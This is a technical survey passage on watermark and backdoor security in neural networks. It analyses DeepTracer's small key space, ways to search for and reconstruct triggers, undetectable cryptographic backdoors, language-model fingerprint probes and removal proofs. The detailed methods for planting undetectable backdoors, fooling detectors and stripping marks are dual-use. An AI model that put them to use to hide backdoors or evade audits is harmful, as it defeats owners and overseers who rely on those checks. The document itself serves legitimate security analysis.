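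### How many keys DeepTracer has

In Yang and colleagues' proof, an attacker must find the four source classes among the task's K classes to crack the watermark. There are C(K,4) = K!/(4!(K−4)!) ways to choose them, so the chance of guessing correctly is 1/C(K,4), which they call negligible.

| Classes (K) | Example | Possible sets of four | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | CIFAR-10 | 210 | 7.7 |
| 100 | CIFAR-100 | 3,921,225 | 21.9 |
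| 1,000 | ImageNet | 41,417,124,750 | 35.3 |
| 9.5 billion | none | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |

The number of combinations grows roughly as K⁴/24, where K is the number of classes, so doubling K multiplies it by about 16. They also write that it grows exponentially with K, which is wrong. The chance of a correct guess is always above 24/K⁴, so it isn't negligible in K. Reaching the usual 128 bits of security would take a classifier with about 9.5 billion classes.

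K is also a poor substitute for a security parameter because the owner can't increase it. A ten-class classifier has 210 possible keys, and using more source classes hardly helps, since ten classes allow at most C(10,5) = 252 sets. With 100 classes, sets of 50 would give about 96 bits, but a CIFAR picture has 1,024 pixels, which leaves about 20 for each of the 50 photographs. The watermark already transferred less well to stolen models with eight source classes than with four.

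The owner could make other choices part of the key. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier scheme that combines pictures from two classes, keeps the source classes, the way of combining them and the target label secret. For ten classes, that gives 45 pairs times eight remaining labels, or 360 keys for each way of combining. For DeepTracer, also counting the 24 possible orders of the four photographs and the six remaining labels would give 30,240 keys, about 15 bits. However, the label adds little security because an attacker with the right collage can get the label by querying the model.

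The formula 1/C(K,4) also assumes that the owner picks the source classes uniformly at random. In DeepTracer, the owner instead picks them by clustering, because that makes the watermark survive theft better. An attacker who can predict the clustering has a better than 1 in 210 chance of guessing the classes.

### Testing guesses

Even with a random choice, the 1/210 success rate applies only to an attacker who makes one guess and never checks it. In the game above, the attacker has the model and can try all 210 sets. For each set, the attacker makes, say, 20 collages from their own photographs and runs them through the model. They look for a set whose collages nearly all get the same label, where that label is not one of the set's four classes.

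The correct set should be easy to spot. Before any filtering of the test pictures, Yang and colleagues' marked CIFAR-10 model gave the target label to nearly all of the correct collages, while an unmarked model gave it to 0.07%. Some incorrect sets might also produce mostly one label, and they did not run this search, so the number of false candidates is unknown. The attacker could check each false candidate with only a few more collages.

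The whole search takes 4,200 queries for ten classes. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a stolen copy levelled off at about a million queries, so a thief who is already copying the model through its interface could add the search with less than half a percent more queries. For 100 classes, the search needs about 78 million pictures. That is a lot to send through someone else's interface, but an attacker with a stolen file, or with a substitute model that has inherited the mark, could run them in a little over two hours on a machine that processes 10,000 pictures a second. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a hundred such machines would need about ten days.

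*Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* raises the same objection to T2SMark, another watermark for generated images, whose master key has only 16 bits, so an attacker can try all 65,536 keys. DeepTracer's key for CIFAR-10 has about half as many bits.

The attacker might not need to search every set. If collages with three correct classes and one wrong class also tend to get the label "frog", the attacker could improve its guess one class at a time. Lv and colleagues make this harder by also training the model on pictures that combine the same two classes in other ways, each labelled with one of its true classes, so that a near miss doesn't trigger the mark. DeepTracer's training objective has no term to prevent this, and its paper doesn't report how the model labels near misses.

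The number of possible keys also doesn't account for what an attacker can learn from marked material. Bas and Furon simulated this for two media watermarks whose keys are directions in a high-dimensional space. The effective key length could exceed 100 bits when the attacker had no marked signals. It fell drastically when the attacker collected some, computed the direction in which they varied most, and used that direction as its guess. The attacker in the cracking game is in a stronger position because it can query the marked model as often as it wants.

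### What the attacker knows about the method

Yang and colleagues reply that an attacker who doesn't know how many source classes a collage contains or how they fit together would have to try every combination of 1 to K classes, which makes recovery "virtually impossible". For ten classes, there are only 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, which adds about two bits. For 100 classes, there are about 10³⁰, but nearly all of them involve dozens of classes and would produce unreadable collages. An attacker who tries only the sizes that Yang and colleagues tested (two, four, six and eight) has to search 510 sets for ten classes and about 1.9 × 10¹¹, or 37 bits, for 100.

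Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the attacker would not face this larger search, because the paper and its published code specify the number of source classes and the layout, so neither is part of the key. The reply would be fair if each owner drew the number of classes and the layout at random from a large collection and kept them secret. A thousand equally likely layouts would add ten bits, bringing the total for CIFAR-10 to about 18 bits. An attacker could still search that many keys in minutes at the speed assumed above.

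Keeping the design secret may not help much. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) examines image watermarks that have no secret key and therefore, by Kerckhoffs' principle, no security. Even if the owner could hide part of the decoder, an attacker who marks a set of images with its own messages can learn enough to recover another user's codeword and forge that user's mark.

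### The adaptive attacks on DeepTracer

Yang and colleagues tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker knows something about the method. In two of them the attacker tried to find the source classes, and in the other two the attacker tried to remove the watermark with different amounts of knowledge about it.

In one attempt to find the classes, the attacker checked whether the model's mistakes on single photographs from the four source classes favoured the target label. They didn't, and the marked model's answers were nearly identical to an unmarked model's. This is weak evidence of secrecy, because the owner trains the mark on collages and trains the model to classify single photographs correctly, so there was little reason to expect the mark to appear in them.

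In the other attempt, the attacker applied the owner's clustering procedure to a stolen model, using three public image datasets. The correct classes were airplane, cat, horse and truck.

| Pictures used | Classes inferred | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | airplane, automobile, cat, frog | 2 of 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | cat, deer, dog, ship | 1 of 4 |
| STL-10 | automobile, dog, frog, ship | 0 of 4 |

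Four classes picked at random from ten would include 1.6 correct ones on average, so the attacker did no better than chance. Yang and colleagues explain that the clustering depends on the owner's private training data and on the unmarked model used to extract features. This is plausible, but it also suggests a better attack. The attacker could train an unmarked model on similar data and run the clustering on that, instead of on a stolen model whose features the watermark has altered. If the owner had trained on a public dataset, the attacker could copy the procedure almost exactly. The four tests include neither this attack nor the search through all 210 sets.

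The other two tests are the fine-tuning attacks with randomly labelled collages. The watermark success rate settled above 40% when the attacker didn't know the source classes and fell to 27.10% when the attacker did. Both rates are above the 20% threshold.

The success rate is only slightly above the threshold, and the attacker did not use everything it knew. With random labels, about one collage in ten is still labeled "frog", so the attacker still trains the model on a weak version of the watermark. An attacker who knows the source classes can find the target label with a few queries and leave it out. The attacker could also label each collage with the class of one of its four photographs, which is roughly what an unmarked model might answer. Either change would probably bring the success rate closer to the threshold or below it.

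### Reconstructing a key

An attacker can also look for a working key without a list of candidates. The attacker uses the stolen model to search for a change to ordinary pictures that makes the model output a particular label. Researchers developed this technique to find malicious backdoors, and it works on watermarks because they are backdoors too. The attacker then fine-tunes the model so that the pattern no longer changes its output.

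In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how many such patterns a watermark leaves available. They called a distorted version of the owner's key an approximate key if it still triggered the watermark. To measure the range of approximate keys, they added random noise to the trigger pictures until the model assigned equal probability to the watermark's label and the next most likely one. A key that tolerates more noise has more approximate keys. On CIFAR-10, a watermark that stamps the word "TEST" on pictures tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.066 for the abstract images of Adi and colleagues.

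The SEW scheme uses a small square of random pixels as the key. It also trains the model on noisy versions of the key with the correct labels, which teaches the model to respond only to the real key. This lowered the noise tolerance from 0.357 to 0.036. The key has 108 numbers (6 × 6 pixels in three colours), so the region of approximate keys shrank by a factor of about (0.357/0.036)¹⁰⁸, more than 10¹⁰⁰. This calculation covers only keys close to the original, not unrelated patterns that might also trigger the mark.

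Qiu and colleagues then attacked the watermarks with three removal methods that reconstruct keys. After each attack, at least 97% of the trigger pictures still worked with the extra training, compared with at most 8% without it. The model kept about 91 to 92% accuracy in both cases. This comparison is convincing because the two versions differ little apart from the extra training. Their broader claim, that a precise key makes a watermark robust, has weaker support. ISSBA, another watermark they compared, had almost the same noise tolerance as SEW on CIFAR-10 (0.037), yet only 4% of its trigger pictures still worked after an attack called Dehydra.

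Dehydra also reduced the abstract-image watermark of Adi and colleagues to 15%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, although the other two methods left it at 76% and 97%. Dehydra removed most of the watermark even though the attacker did not have the owner's hundred images, so the key was still secret if secrecy means only that an attacker cannot recover it exactly.

A watermark usually has to tolerate some distortion, but a detector that tolerates distortion tends to accept inexact keys as well, so requiring a precise key may make the watermark less robust. *Practical Key Length of Watermarking Systems* found this trade-off between robustness and key length in two families of media watermarks. The trade-off isn't universal, however. When Bas and Furon compared two ways of embedding a mark for the same detector, the one that better resisted random noise also had the longer effective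 key.

### Key secrecy, unremovability and unforgeability

The 2018 definitions by Adi and colleagues have no separate requirement for key secrecy. They require that no efficient attacker can remove the mark (unremovability) or pass verification under the owner's public key without knowing the marking key (unforgeability). The marking key has two parts, the trigger set with its labels and the random strings that open the commitments. The consequences are very different if only the trigger set leaks than if both parts do.

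An attacker who recovers the trigger images can get their labels by running them through the model. The attacker can then continue training the model on those images with other labels, mixed with ordinary pictures to preserve accuracy, until verification fails. Adi and colleagues accept that this works. They assume that a backdoor is hard to remove "unless one has knowledge of the trigger set". Unremovability therefore requires the trigger set to stay secret, since any efficient method of extracting the images would also give a way to remove the mark. Adi and colleagues do not prove that the trigger set cannot be efficiently extracted from the model; that is part of their assumption that the backdoor is hard to remove. They do argue that random images and random labels make it extremely hard to reconstruct the set by working backwards through the network.

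The verification rule allows about six misses in 100, so an attacker who recovers only seven of the images and retrains the model on them makes verification fail, even though the other 93 still work and the seven reveal nothing about them. A more lenient rule would make this attack harder. If the judge required only 50 matches, the attacker would have to recover more than half of the set, and an unrelated ten-class model would still have a probability below 10⁻²³ of reaching 50 by luck.

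To forge an ownership claim, an attacker must pass verification under the owner's vk. This also requires the random strings that open the commitments, and the model contains no information about those strings.

An attacker can't compute the values that open the commitments from the trigger images and the commitments themselves. If it could, it would also open a substituted commitment to a trigger image that the commitment never contained, which the binding property rules out. Adi and colleagues use the same substitution in their reduction for forgers, and it works even if the attacker knows the trigger set. Unforgeability therefore still holds if the trigger set leaks, but not if the complete marking key leaks, because the attacker could submit that key.

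A secret key is necessary for an unremovable watermark but not sufficient, as Wang's experiments show. In Wang's watermark for image generators, the component of the model's output along a secret direction follows a sine wave, sin(2πt), over the course of generation. Because the wave is public, an attacker without any part of the key can query the model at many points and times, estimate the part of its output that follows the wave, and subtract it. Wang tried this with 16,384 queries on models that carried 32-bit messages. The owner could recover every bit before the attack but only 48% afterwards, about what guessing would give, and image quality hardly changed. Subtracting a cosine wave instead, as a control, left the message intact. Wang therefore recommends the watermark only for audits in which nobody is trying to remove it.

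Not every watermark has to depend on secrecy to survive. Retraining easily removes a memorised trigger set because the model's ordinary task doesn't depend on a hundred abstract images. DeepTracer is designed to tie the mark so closely to the ordinary task that an attacker can't remove it even with the key, and the 27.10% result gives this some support. But DeepTracer has no commitments, so a leak still exposes the owner to forgery. Anyone who knows the four classes, the layout and the label can make 2,000 collages that pass verification on the owner's model, and the protocol gives a judge no way to tell them from the owner's.

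## Detecting a watermark and hiding it

A thief who cannot recover the marking key may still want to know whether a stolen model has a watermark. The thief can sell an unmarked copy as it is, or keep altering a marked one until the signs of the watermark disappear. Boenisch lists a requirement against such detection and calls it secrecy, while other researchers call it covertness or undetectability.

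Wang and Kerschbaum (2021), in *RIGA*, define it with a short game:

1. The challenger trains one model normally and another with a watermark.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two and gives it to the attacker.
3. The attacker says whether the model is marked.

The watermark is undetectable if no efficient attacker can guess whether it is present with a success probability non-negligibly above one half. Wang and Kerschbaum consider undetectability useful but not strictly necessary, because its main benefit is to discourage attempts to remove the mark.

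*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes black-box undetectability, which holds against attackers who can only query the model, from white-box undetectability, which holds against attackers who can read every weight. The white-box version is stronger because anyone with the weights can also run queries.

### Undetectability and key secrecy

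White-box undetectability implies key secrecy whenever an attacker can test a key. Suppose a cracking method recovers a working key from 10% of marked models. A detector can run this method on a model, build test inputs from the result and answer "marked" if they work. If the method never finds a working key in an unmarked model, the detector is right for 10% of marked models and all unmarked ones, or 55% overall. That is well above one half, so a mark with a crackable key is detectable.

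A working key doesn't show that a model is marked if anyone can fit one to an unmarked model. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* describes this weakness in the first weight-based watermark, which multiplies some of a model's weights by a secret matrix to read out a message. An attacker can leave the weights unchanged and train a new matrix that reads out any message they choose.

A watermark can be detectable even when its key is secret. For example, an owner could add a text file that reads "this model has a watermark" without revealing the key. More realistically, the threat model in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* assumes the attacker knows which layers contain the mark and has the original training data. The attacker still doesn't know which weights in those layers matter. To select them, the owner hashes the secret key into a string of bits, repeats the string along the weights, and keeps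 only the weights lined up with a 1. Repeating this step narrows the selection further. In the paper's example with 16 weights, the owner and an attacker with a different key each keep eight after one round, four of which are the same. After two rounds, they each keep four and share none.

### Statistical traces in the weights

Owners usually embed a weight-based watermark by adding a penalty during training that grows with the distance between the message read from the weights and the intended message. The penalty pushes some weights towards values that ordinary training would not have produced. Wang and Kerschbaum report that early schemes changed the weights so much that a person could spot the change in a plot of them.

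In a more systematic attack, called property inference, the attacker trains many models, watermarks some of them with the published method, and then trains another network to detect the watermark from a model's weights. The attacker does not need the owner's key, only enough computing power to train the models. An attacker who suspects a trigger set can use the same approach, since the method for embedding one is also public.

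Wang and Kerschbaum tested three watermarking methods this way, each with a 256-bit message. They gave the attacker the training data, the architecture and the location of the marked layer. The detector's accuracy rose above 95% within ten passes over its training data. DeepSigns, the method that disturbed the weights least, was the hardest to detect, but its weights still contained patterns that the detector could learn.

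Their defence, RIGA, builds a detector into the marking process. The owner first trains 500 unmarked models for the same task and collects their weights. The owner then trains the marked model and a detector in alternation. The detector learns to tell the marked model's weights from the unmarked ones, and the marked model learns to make the detector fail. The marked model's training objective is

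E = E_task + 0.01 E_wm + 0.1 E_det,

where E_task penalises mistakes on the ordinary task, E_wm penalises errors in the embedded message, and E_det penalises weights that the detector recognises as marked. With this third term, the accuracy of property inference rarely rose above 60%, and the marked models classified about as well as unmarked ones.

That is a large improvement, but a 60% success rate still means the watermark is not undetectable as the game defines it. Small advantages add up when an attacker has many models to examine. If a company marks either all of its models or none, and a detector is right about each one 60% of the time with independent errors, a majority vote over 101 models is right about 98% of the time. The result also covers only one kind of detector, and an attacker may find a better one. Training 500 unmarked models is affordable for a small image classifier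 but not for a large language model.

RIGA also leaves the model's answers unchanged. Wang and Kerschbaum point out that such a watermark cannot transfer to a substitute model trained on those answers, so the owner gives up protection against extraction to keep the watermark hidden.

### Reconstructing triggers from behaviour

An attacker can also look for a watermark in the model's behaviour. Trigger reconstruction, which the previous section described as a step towards removal, searches for a change to ordinary pictures that makes the model give them all one label. To detect a watermark, the attacker runs the same search on an unmarked model and compares the results. The search on the unmarked model has to produce something that resembles the class with that label, while the search on a marked model may find an artificial pattern that works as a substitute for the owner's key.

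Qiu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, a standard search of this kind, and found that ordinary watermarks produced patterns that revealed them, while the patterns from their own scheme, SEW, looked almost the same as those from unmarked models. They attribute this to the key's noise tolerance. Before SEW's extra training, the key tolerated about five times as much noise as ordinary pictures did, and afterwards it tolerated about half as much as they did. A search is more likely to find whatever tolerates more noise, so after the training it finds natural features of the class before the key. They also note that the random labels used by Adi and colleagues make the search harder, because the triggers don't all share one label.

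For language models, researchers use a simpler probe called Token Forcing. Many language-model watermarks, usually called fingerprints, train the model to give a fixed response to a secret prompt. *DNF* (2026) describes the probe, which feeds the model single tokens from its vocabulary, either alone or inside a standard chat template, and checks whether the fixed response appears without the secret prompt. The probe detected an older fingerprint called IF in every case and another, Chain&Hash, in half of cases. *KinGuard* (2026) reports the same rates for those fingerprints and 0% for its own, which tests whether a model knows certain facts and has no fixed response.

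These rates are a poor guide to what a thief could find. The tester knows the secret response and counts a hit when it appears, but a thief would have to notice an unfamiliar response among thousands of outputs. The 0% results are no more informative. *ForgetMark* (2026), whose fingerprint consists of things the model has been made to forget, lists 0% "by construction" because the probe looks for a fixed response and the fingerprint has none. A probe designed for forgotten knowledge might detect it.

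### What training labels can hide

A reconstruction method may fail because it is poor or because the trigger itself is hard to work out. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, rules out the second explanation for one common way of planting triggers, once the attacker has enough examples. In this setting, a rule V outputs 1 for triggers and 0 for other inputs, and a public training procedure learns about V only from labelled examples. The resulting model must apply V correctly to new inputs.

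Suppose an owner plants such a rule with m examples. Anyone else who has m examples from the same source can run the same training procedure and get a model that also follows the rule. They can then test an input by checking whether their model gives the trigger response, and this works about as well as the owner's mark does. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the owner's training can't learn it either. So such a rule, unlike an encryption key, can't be both easy for the owner to install and infeasible for everyone else to recover.

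Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. In the other, the owner multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table gives the range of scores across the four models after training on 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

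| Measure | Secret position | Secret weights |
|---|---|---|
| Marked model, on its training examples | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Marked model, on new inputs | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Reconstruction, on new inputs | 85–93% | 48–51% |

The owner and the person reconstructing the rule succeeded together or failed together, although the key was secret in both versions.

The theorem assumes that the attacker has labelled triggers, and getting them may be the hard part. A second experiment measured how hard it is. A text was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings. The attacker used PICCOLO, an existing reconstruction method, to propose likely triggers and the marked model to label them. With one or two strings, the attacker needed no more examples than if the owner had supplied correct labels. With three to eight, the attacker needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs did not get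 within 5% error using 10,000 examples.

The result applies to DeepTracer, which uses labels to teach the model a rule about collages. DeepTracer's key therefore can't be cryptographically secret from someone who collects enough labelled collages. The memorised images of Adi and colleagues are closer to the right-hand column of the table, where the models memorised most of their training examples without learning any rule that could be reconstructed.

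Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover information that reaches the model in other ways, for example if the owner edits the weights directly or controls the random numbers used in training. The known cryptographic backdoors rely on such methods.

### Triggers with digital signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues develop their first construction from a simpler one that fails. The owner divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. A small circuit beside the classifier checks whether the number of positive coordinates in each group is odd or even. If all n results match the secret bits, the circuit overrides the classifier's output. A given input triggers it by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the owner can turn any input into a trigger by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. But the circuit has to contain the secret bits to check for a match, so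 anyone who reads the network can make triggers too.

A digital signature removes this weakness because checking a signature and making one require different keys. The model treats each input as three parts: a message w, one bit y and a candidate signature σ. It computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise,

where h is the original classifier with outputs between −1 and 1. The circuit contains only the public verification key. The owner keeps the signing key, which appears nowhere in the model, and uses it to turn any w into a trigger for either output.

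Someone who reads the weights can therefore recognise a trigger but can't create one, because that would require forging a signature. For the same reason, the construction is black-box undetectable. The marked and unmarked models give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an attacker who can tell them apart by queries must have submitted one. Running that attacker and checking each of its queries with the verification key would then yield a forgery.

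An attacker who can request triggers for inputs of its choice is no better at making a new one than an attacker who has only the model. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability. It follows from the signature game described earlier, in which the attacker sees many genuine signatures and still can't produce another. But an old trigger still works if someone sends it again, because its signature remains valid.

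Ngo and colleagues turned this construction into an ownership watermark. They used 100 pictures of handwritten digits as messages, gave each a wrong label derived from a secret key, and signed them with Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. With valid signatures, the marked models gave the assigned label for all 100 pictures. Without valid signatures, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the assigned label for 14% of the pictures and an ImageNet classifier for 0%.

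In these tests, the auditor supplied the signatures separately from the pictures, but a thief's web service may accept only pictures. In another experiment, Ngo and colleagues hid the signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 pixel values, enough for the 512 bits of an Ed25519 signature but not for the roughly 19,000 bits of a Dilithium2 signature. An owner who needs to send the signature inside a small picture would have to give up the quantum-resistant scheme.

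### Why secrecy does not prevent removal

A thief with the whole file can remove the signature-checking circuit by finding the switch that chooses between the circuit's answer and the classifier's, then connecting the classifier directly to the output. The thief still doesn't know the signing key and can't make triggers, so the scheme keeps its key secret even though its watermark can be removed.

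Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, but their proof assumes that the thief leaves the circuit alone. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the circuit in their basic construction. They show that for certain signature schemes it can be a shallow neural network of about four layers, which would look less out of place inside a large model, but they don't prove that someone inspecting the model carefully would miss it.

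### A backdoor that readers of the weights cannot see

Their second construction does hide the backdoor from readers of the weights, but only in a special type of network. It has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Each hidden unit i computes

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, gᵢ is a list of random weights, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is their inner product and bᵢ is a random shift. Training adjusts only how the output layer combines these values, and the sign of the total determines the class.

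The owner plants the backdoor by drawing the weights gᵢ from a slightly altered distribution, so that for one secret vector s every inner product ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of their total, so the classifier switches to the other class. The rest of the training follows the normal procedure and uses the normal data.

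To anyone without s, the altered weights look like ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method for telling them apart would also solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't feasibly solve these problems. If they are right, no efficient detector can work without s, including property inference with any number of practice models. By comparison, the evidence that RIGA hides its watermark covers only the detectors its designers tried.

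The weakness is that every trigger contains the key, s. Anyone who sees both an input x and its altered version x + s can subtract x to recover s. An owner who used this as a watermark would risk revealing the key in the first test, because whoever runs the suspect model could record both versions.

| Construction | Hidden from queries | Hidden from readers of the weights | Still secret after someone sees a trigger |
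|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bits in a circuit | Yes | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random hidden layer | Yes | Yes | No |

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one construction could give all three kinds of protection in a natural training procedure, and whether the hidden backdoor can survive further training of the random layer. The second question matters in practice because developers normally train every layer of a network.

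### How hard it is to find a trigger

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks how hard it is to detect a trigger, whatever method the owner used. The trigger is a patch at a fixed position, and each of its values comes from a finite list, like pixel values in a digital picture. Detecting a trigger means deciding whether some choice of patch values makes the network give a chosen label to every allowed input.

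Wurm proves that for networks with ReLU units, a standard type, this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. That level contains problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible response, where a computer can quickly check any one choice and response. Because this problem is complete, every problem in that level can be efficiently translated into it, so it is at least as hard as all of them.

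The proof translates a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether a first player can set some true-or-false variables so that a formula is true however an opponent sets the rest. Wurm takes the formula's negation, written as a list of m conditions, and builds a network that counts how many of them an input satisfies. The patch holds the first player's variables, and the rest of the input holds the opponent's. The network outputs the chosen label when the count is below m. A patch therefore works on every input exactly when the opponent can never satisfy all m conditions, which would make the formula false.

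Finding triggers is therefore probably harder than certifying robustness, which means proving that a network's answer stays the same throughout a given region of inputs. Robustness certification belongs to the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, no scanner that makes a polynomial number of calls to a robustness checker can settle every case.

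The proof depends on restricting patch values to a finite list. If a patch value could be any real number, the first player could set a variable to one half, which the network would treat as neither true nor false. This can produce a trigger even when the puzzle has no solution. Wurm suggests this may explain why search methods that treat pixels as continuous sometimes report triggers in clean models. It is not yet known whether the continuous problem is equally hard.

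None of this makes a particular watermark safe. NP-completeness implies that no efficient method solves every instance unless P = NP, but the instances that owners create may all be easy. A patch of nine pixels, each black or white, has only 512 possible fillings. An attacker can try each one on 100 pictures with 51,200 classifications, which takes about five seconds at 10,000 pictures a second. A larger patch doesn't guarantee safety either. The random coloured squares that Qiu and colleagues used as keys had far too many possible fillings to try one by one, but when the model hadn't been given the extra training, searches guided by its responses found substitutes good enough to remove the mark. Wurm's problem also covers only a patch that works on every input, so it leaves out a memorised list like that of Adi and colleagues.

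A key needs to be hard to find when the owner draws it at random, but a problem's worst-case hardness usually doesn't guarantee that random instances are hard. Lattice problems are a rare exception, so the backdoor in the random hidden layer has a stronger guarantee. A method that detected it in randomly generated networks would also solve the hardest instances of the underlying lattice problem.

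## Verification after the model is changed: definitions and proofs

DeepTracer's robustness condition requires the watermark to survive any attack on the model:

Verify(Attack(f_w), Vk) = 1.

The formula covers not only an attacker who sets every weight to zero but also one who replaces the marked model with an independently trained one, f_h. DeepTracer's uniqueness condition requires verification to fail for f_h, so the formula, read literally, contradicts it. Yang and colleagues came close to the all-zero case when they compressed the weights of a marked CIFAR-10 model to two bits each. The watermark success rate fell to 0.05%, but accuracy fell to 10.04%, about the level of random guessing.

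A usable definition has to limit the attacker in three ways. The altered model must still perform about as well as the original, because otherwise the attacker could remove the watermark by ruining the model. The attacker's effort must be limited, because anyone with enough computing power and data can train a new model. The attacker's knowledge must also be limited, because someone who has the trigger set or the original weights can often remove the watermark with little effort. The formal definitions differ mainly in which of these limits they depend on most.

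### The 2018 game

Adi and colleagues define unremovability with this game:

1. The challenger runs the honest protocol, which produces the unmarked model M, the marked model M̂ and the keys mk and vk.
2. The attacker receives M̂, the public commitments vk and access to the ground-truth function f. It outputs a model M̃.
3. The attacker wins if M̃ is about as accurate as M and Verify(mk, vk, M̃) = 0.

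The watermark is unremovable if every efficient attacker wins with only negligible probability. The attacker lacks only mk. It has all the weights, knows the marking method and can get the correct label for any input it has time to query.

The accuracy condition in step 3 rules out the all-zero model, but the limit on the attacker's computation is too loose. "Efficient" means polynomial time, and in the paper's definitions Train is a polynomial-time algorithm that needs only access to f. An attacker can ignore M̂, run Train and submit the accurate, unmarked result, so no scheme meets the definition as written.

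Adi and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that an attacker can always train a model from scratch, and their proof limits the attacker to a time t much shorter than Train needs. Both times are polynomial in n, so the usual standard of feasibility, polynomial running time, doesn't separate them. The theorem is meant to show that removing the mark should not take much less time than training a new model.

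### Persistency

The proof relies on persistency, one of the properties that make a backdoor "strong". Suppose an algorithm takes an accurate backdoored model and, in time t and without knowing the trigger set, returns an accurate model without the backdoor. Persistency requires the same algorithm to return an accurate model in time t from any starting model, even one with random weights, which amounts to training a classifier from scratch.

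An attacker can easily get around this condition by adding a step to its removal algorithm that tests the starting model on a few hundred labelled pictures and returns it unchanged if it does badly. The modified algorithm still removes the backdoor from good models but leaves useless models useless, which persistency forbids. The same step works for an attacker that trains a new model from scratch whenever the starting model passes the test, so no backdoor is persistent for every t. If t has to be shorter than the training time, persistency holds only when no algorithm can remove the backdoor in time t, which is nearly what the theorem is meant to prove.

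The persistency assumption also doesn't cover every attacker who can win the game. It covers attackers who clear at least a fraction 1 − ε of the trigger set, but an attacker wins once more than a fraction ε of the triggers fail. With 100 triggers and ε = 0.06, seven failures are enough to win, while the assumption covers only attackers who clear at least 94. An attacker who clears half of them wins without contradicting persistency. A stronger version of persistency would close this gap, but the theorem would then assume even more.

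### The removal proof

The proof assumes that nobody can train an accurate model in time t, but that some attacker A wins the game in about that time. Persistency applies to algorithms that receive only a model and access to f. A also receives the commitments, so Adi and colleagues first show that A doesn't need them.

1. Draw an unrelated trigger set. In vk, replace the commitments to the owner's first trigger image and label with commitments to the first image and label of the unrelated set. Because the commitments hide their contents, A behaves almost exactly as before.
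2. Replace the remaining pairs one at a time, until vk contains nothing about the owner's trigger set. If each replaced commitment changes A's chance of success by at most 2⁻¹²⁸, then with n = 128 the 256 replacements change it by at most 2⁻¹²⁰.
3. Build an algorithm T that takes a marked model, generates an unrelated vk of its own and runs A on both. By the previous steps, T removes the backdoor about as often as A does, and it takes hardly any longer.
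4. By persistency, T can also turn an arbitrary model into an accurate one in about time t. This contradicts the assumption that nobody can.

Cryptographers call the one-by-one replacement a hybrid argument. This part of the proof is convincing, and it means an owner can publish the commitments without helping a thief remove the mark. The mark's own resistance to removal depends entirely on the unproved assumption of persistency.

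They also mention limiting the attacker differently, by allowing unlimited computing power but restricting access to correct labels. Unremovability would then depend on what the attacker knows.

### An attacker who does not know the original

Christ and colleagues' definition assumes that the attacker has limited knowledge. Their scheme, described earlier, adds a secret random number with standard deviation σ to the bias of each of a language model's m tokens. In their removability game, the challenger draws an original model, marks it and gives the marked version to the attacker. The attacker wins by returning a model in which the detector finds no mark and whose biases are within distance ℓ of the original biases.

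This distance from the original model replaces accuracy as the measure of quality, so any move away from the original counts as damage. That makes a proof possible, but a very different model fails the quality condition even if it writes equally good text.

Marking moves the biases by a distance of about σ√m. By the theorem, removing the mark requires a change of at least the order of σm/√log m, which is larger by a factor of nearly √m. The theorem assumes that an attacker who has seen the marked biases believes the originals are normally distributed around them, with standard deviation σ in every direction.

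Let w* be the original list of m biases and w the marked one, both treated as points in m-dimensional space. For a suspect model with biases z, the detector computes the score (z − w*)·(w − w*) and reports a mark if the score is at least τσ²m, where τ is a constant between 0 and 1. The points that score exactly τσ²m form a hyperplane between w* and w, perpendicular to the line joining them. To remove the mark, an attacker has to move the biases from w across this hyperplane. An attacker who knows w* can move straight towards it and, if τ is one half, reaches the hyperplane halfway. Without w*, the attacker has to guess a direction, and when m is large nearly all directions are almost parallel to the hyperplane.

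Let u be the attacker's change and v = w* − w the change that would restore the original, which the attacker doesn't know. The score is |v|² − u·v, where |v|² is close to σ²m. For an attacker with the assumed beliefs, u·v is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ|u|. If τ is one half, the attack succeeds only when u·v exceeds σ²m/2, or equivalently when a standard normal variable exceeds σm/(2|u|). The table uses σ = 0.5 and m = 50,000, roughly the vocabulary size of the OPT models that Christ and colleagues tested.

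| Length of the attacker's change | Typical change to each bias | Chance of removing the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 112 (same as the mark) | 0.5 | below 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰ |
| 1,250 | 5.6 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 2,500 | 11 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6,250 | 28 | 2% |
| 12,500 | 56 | 16% |

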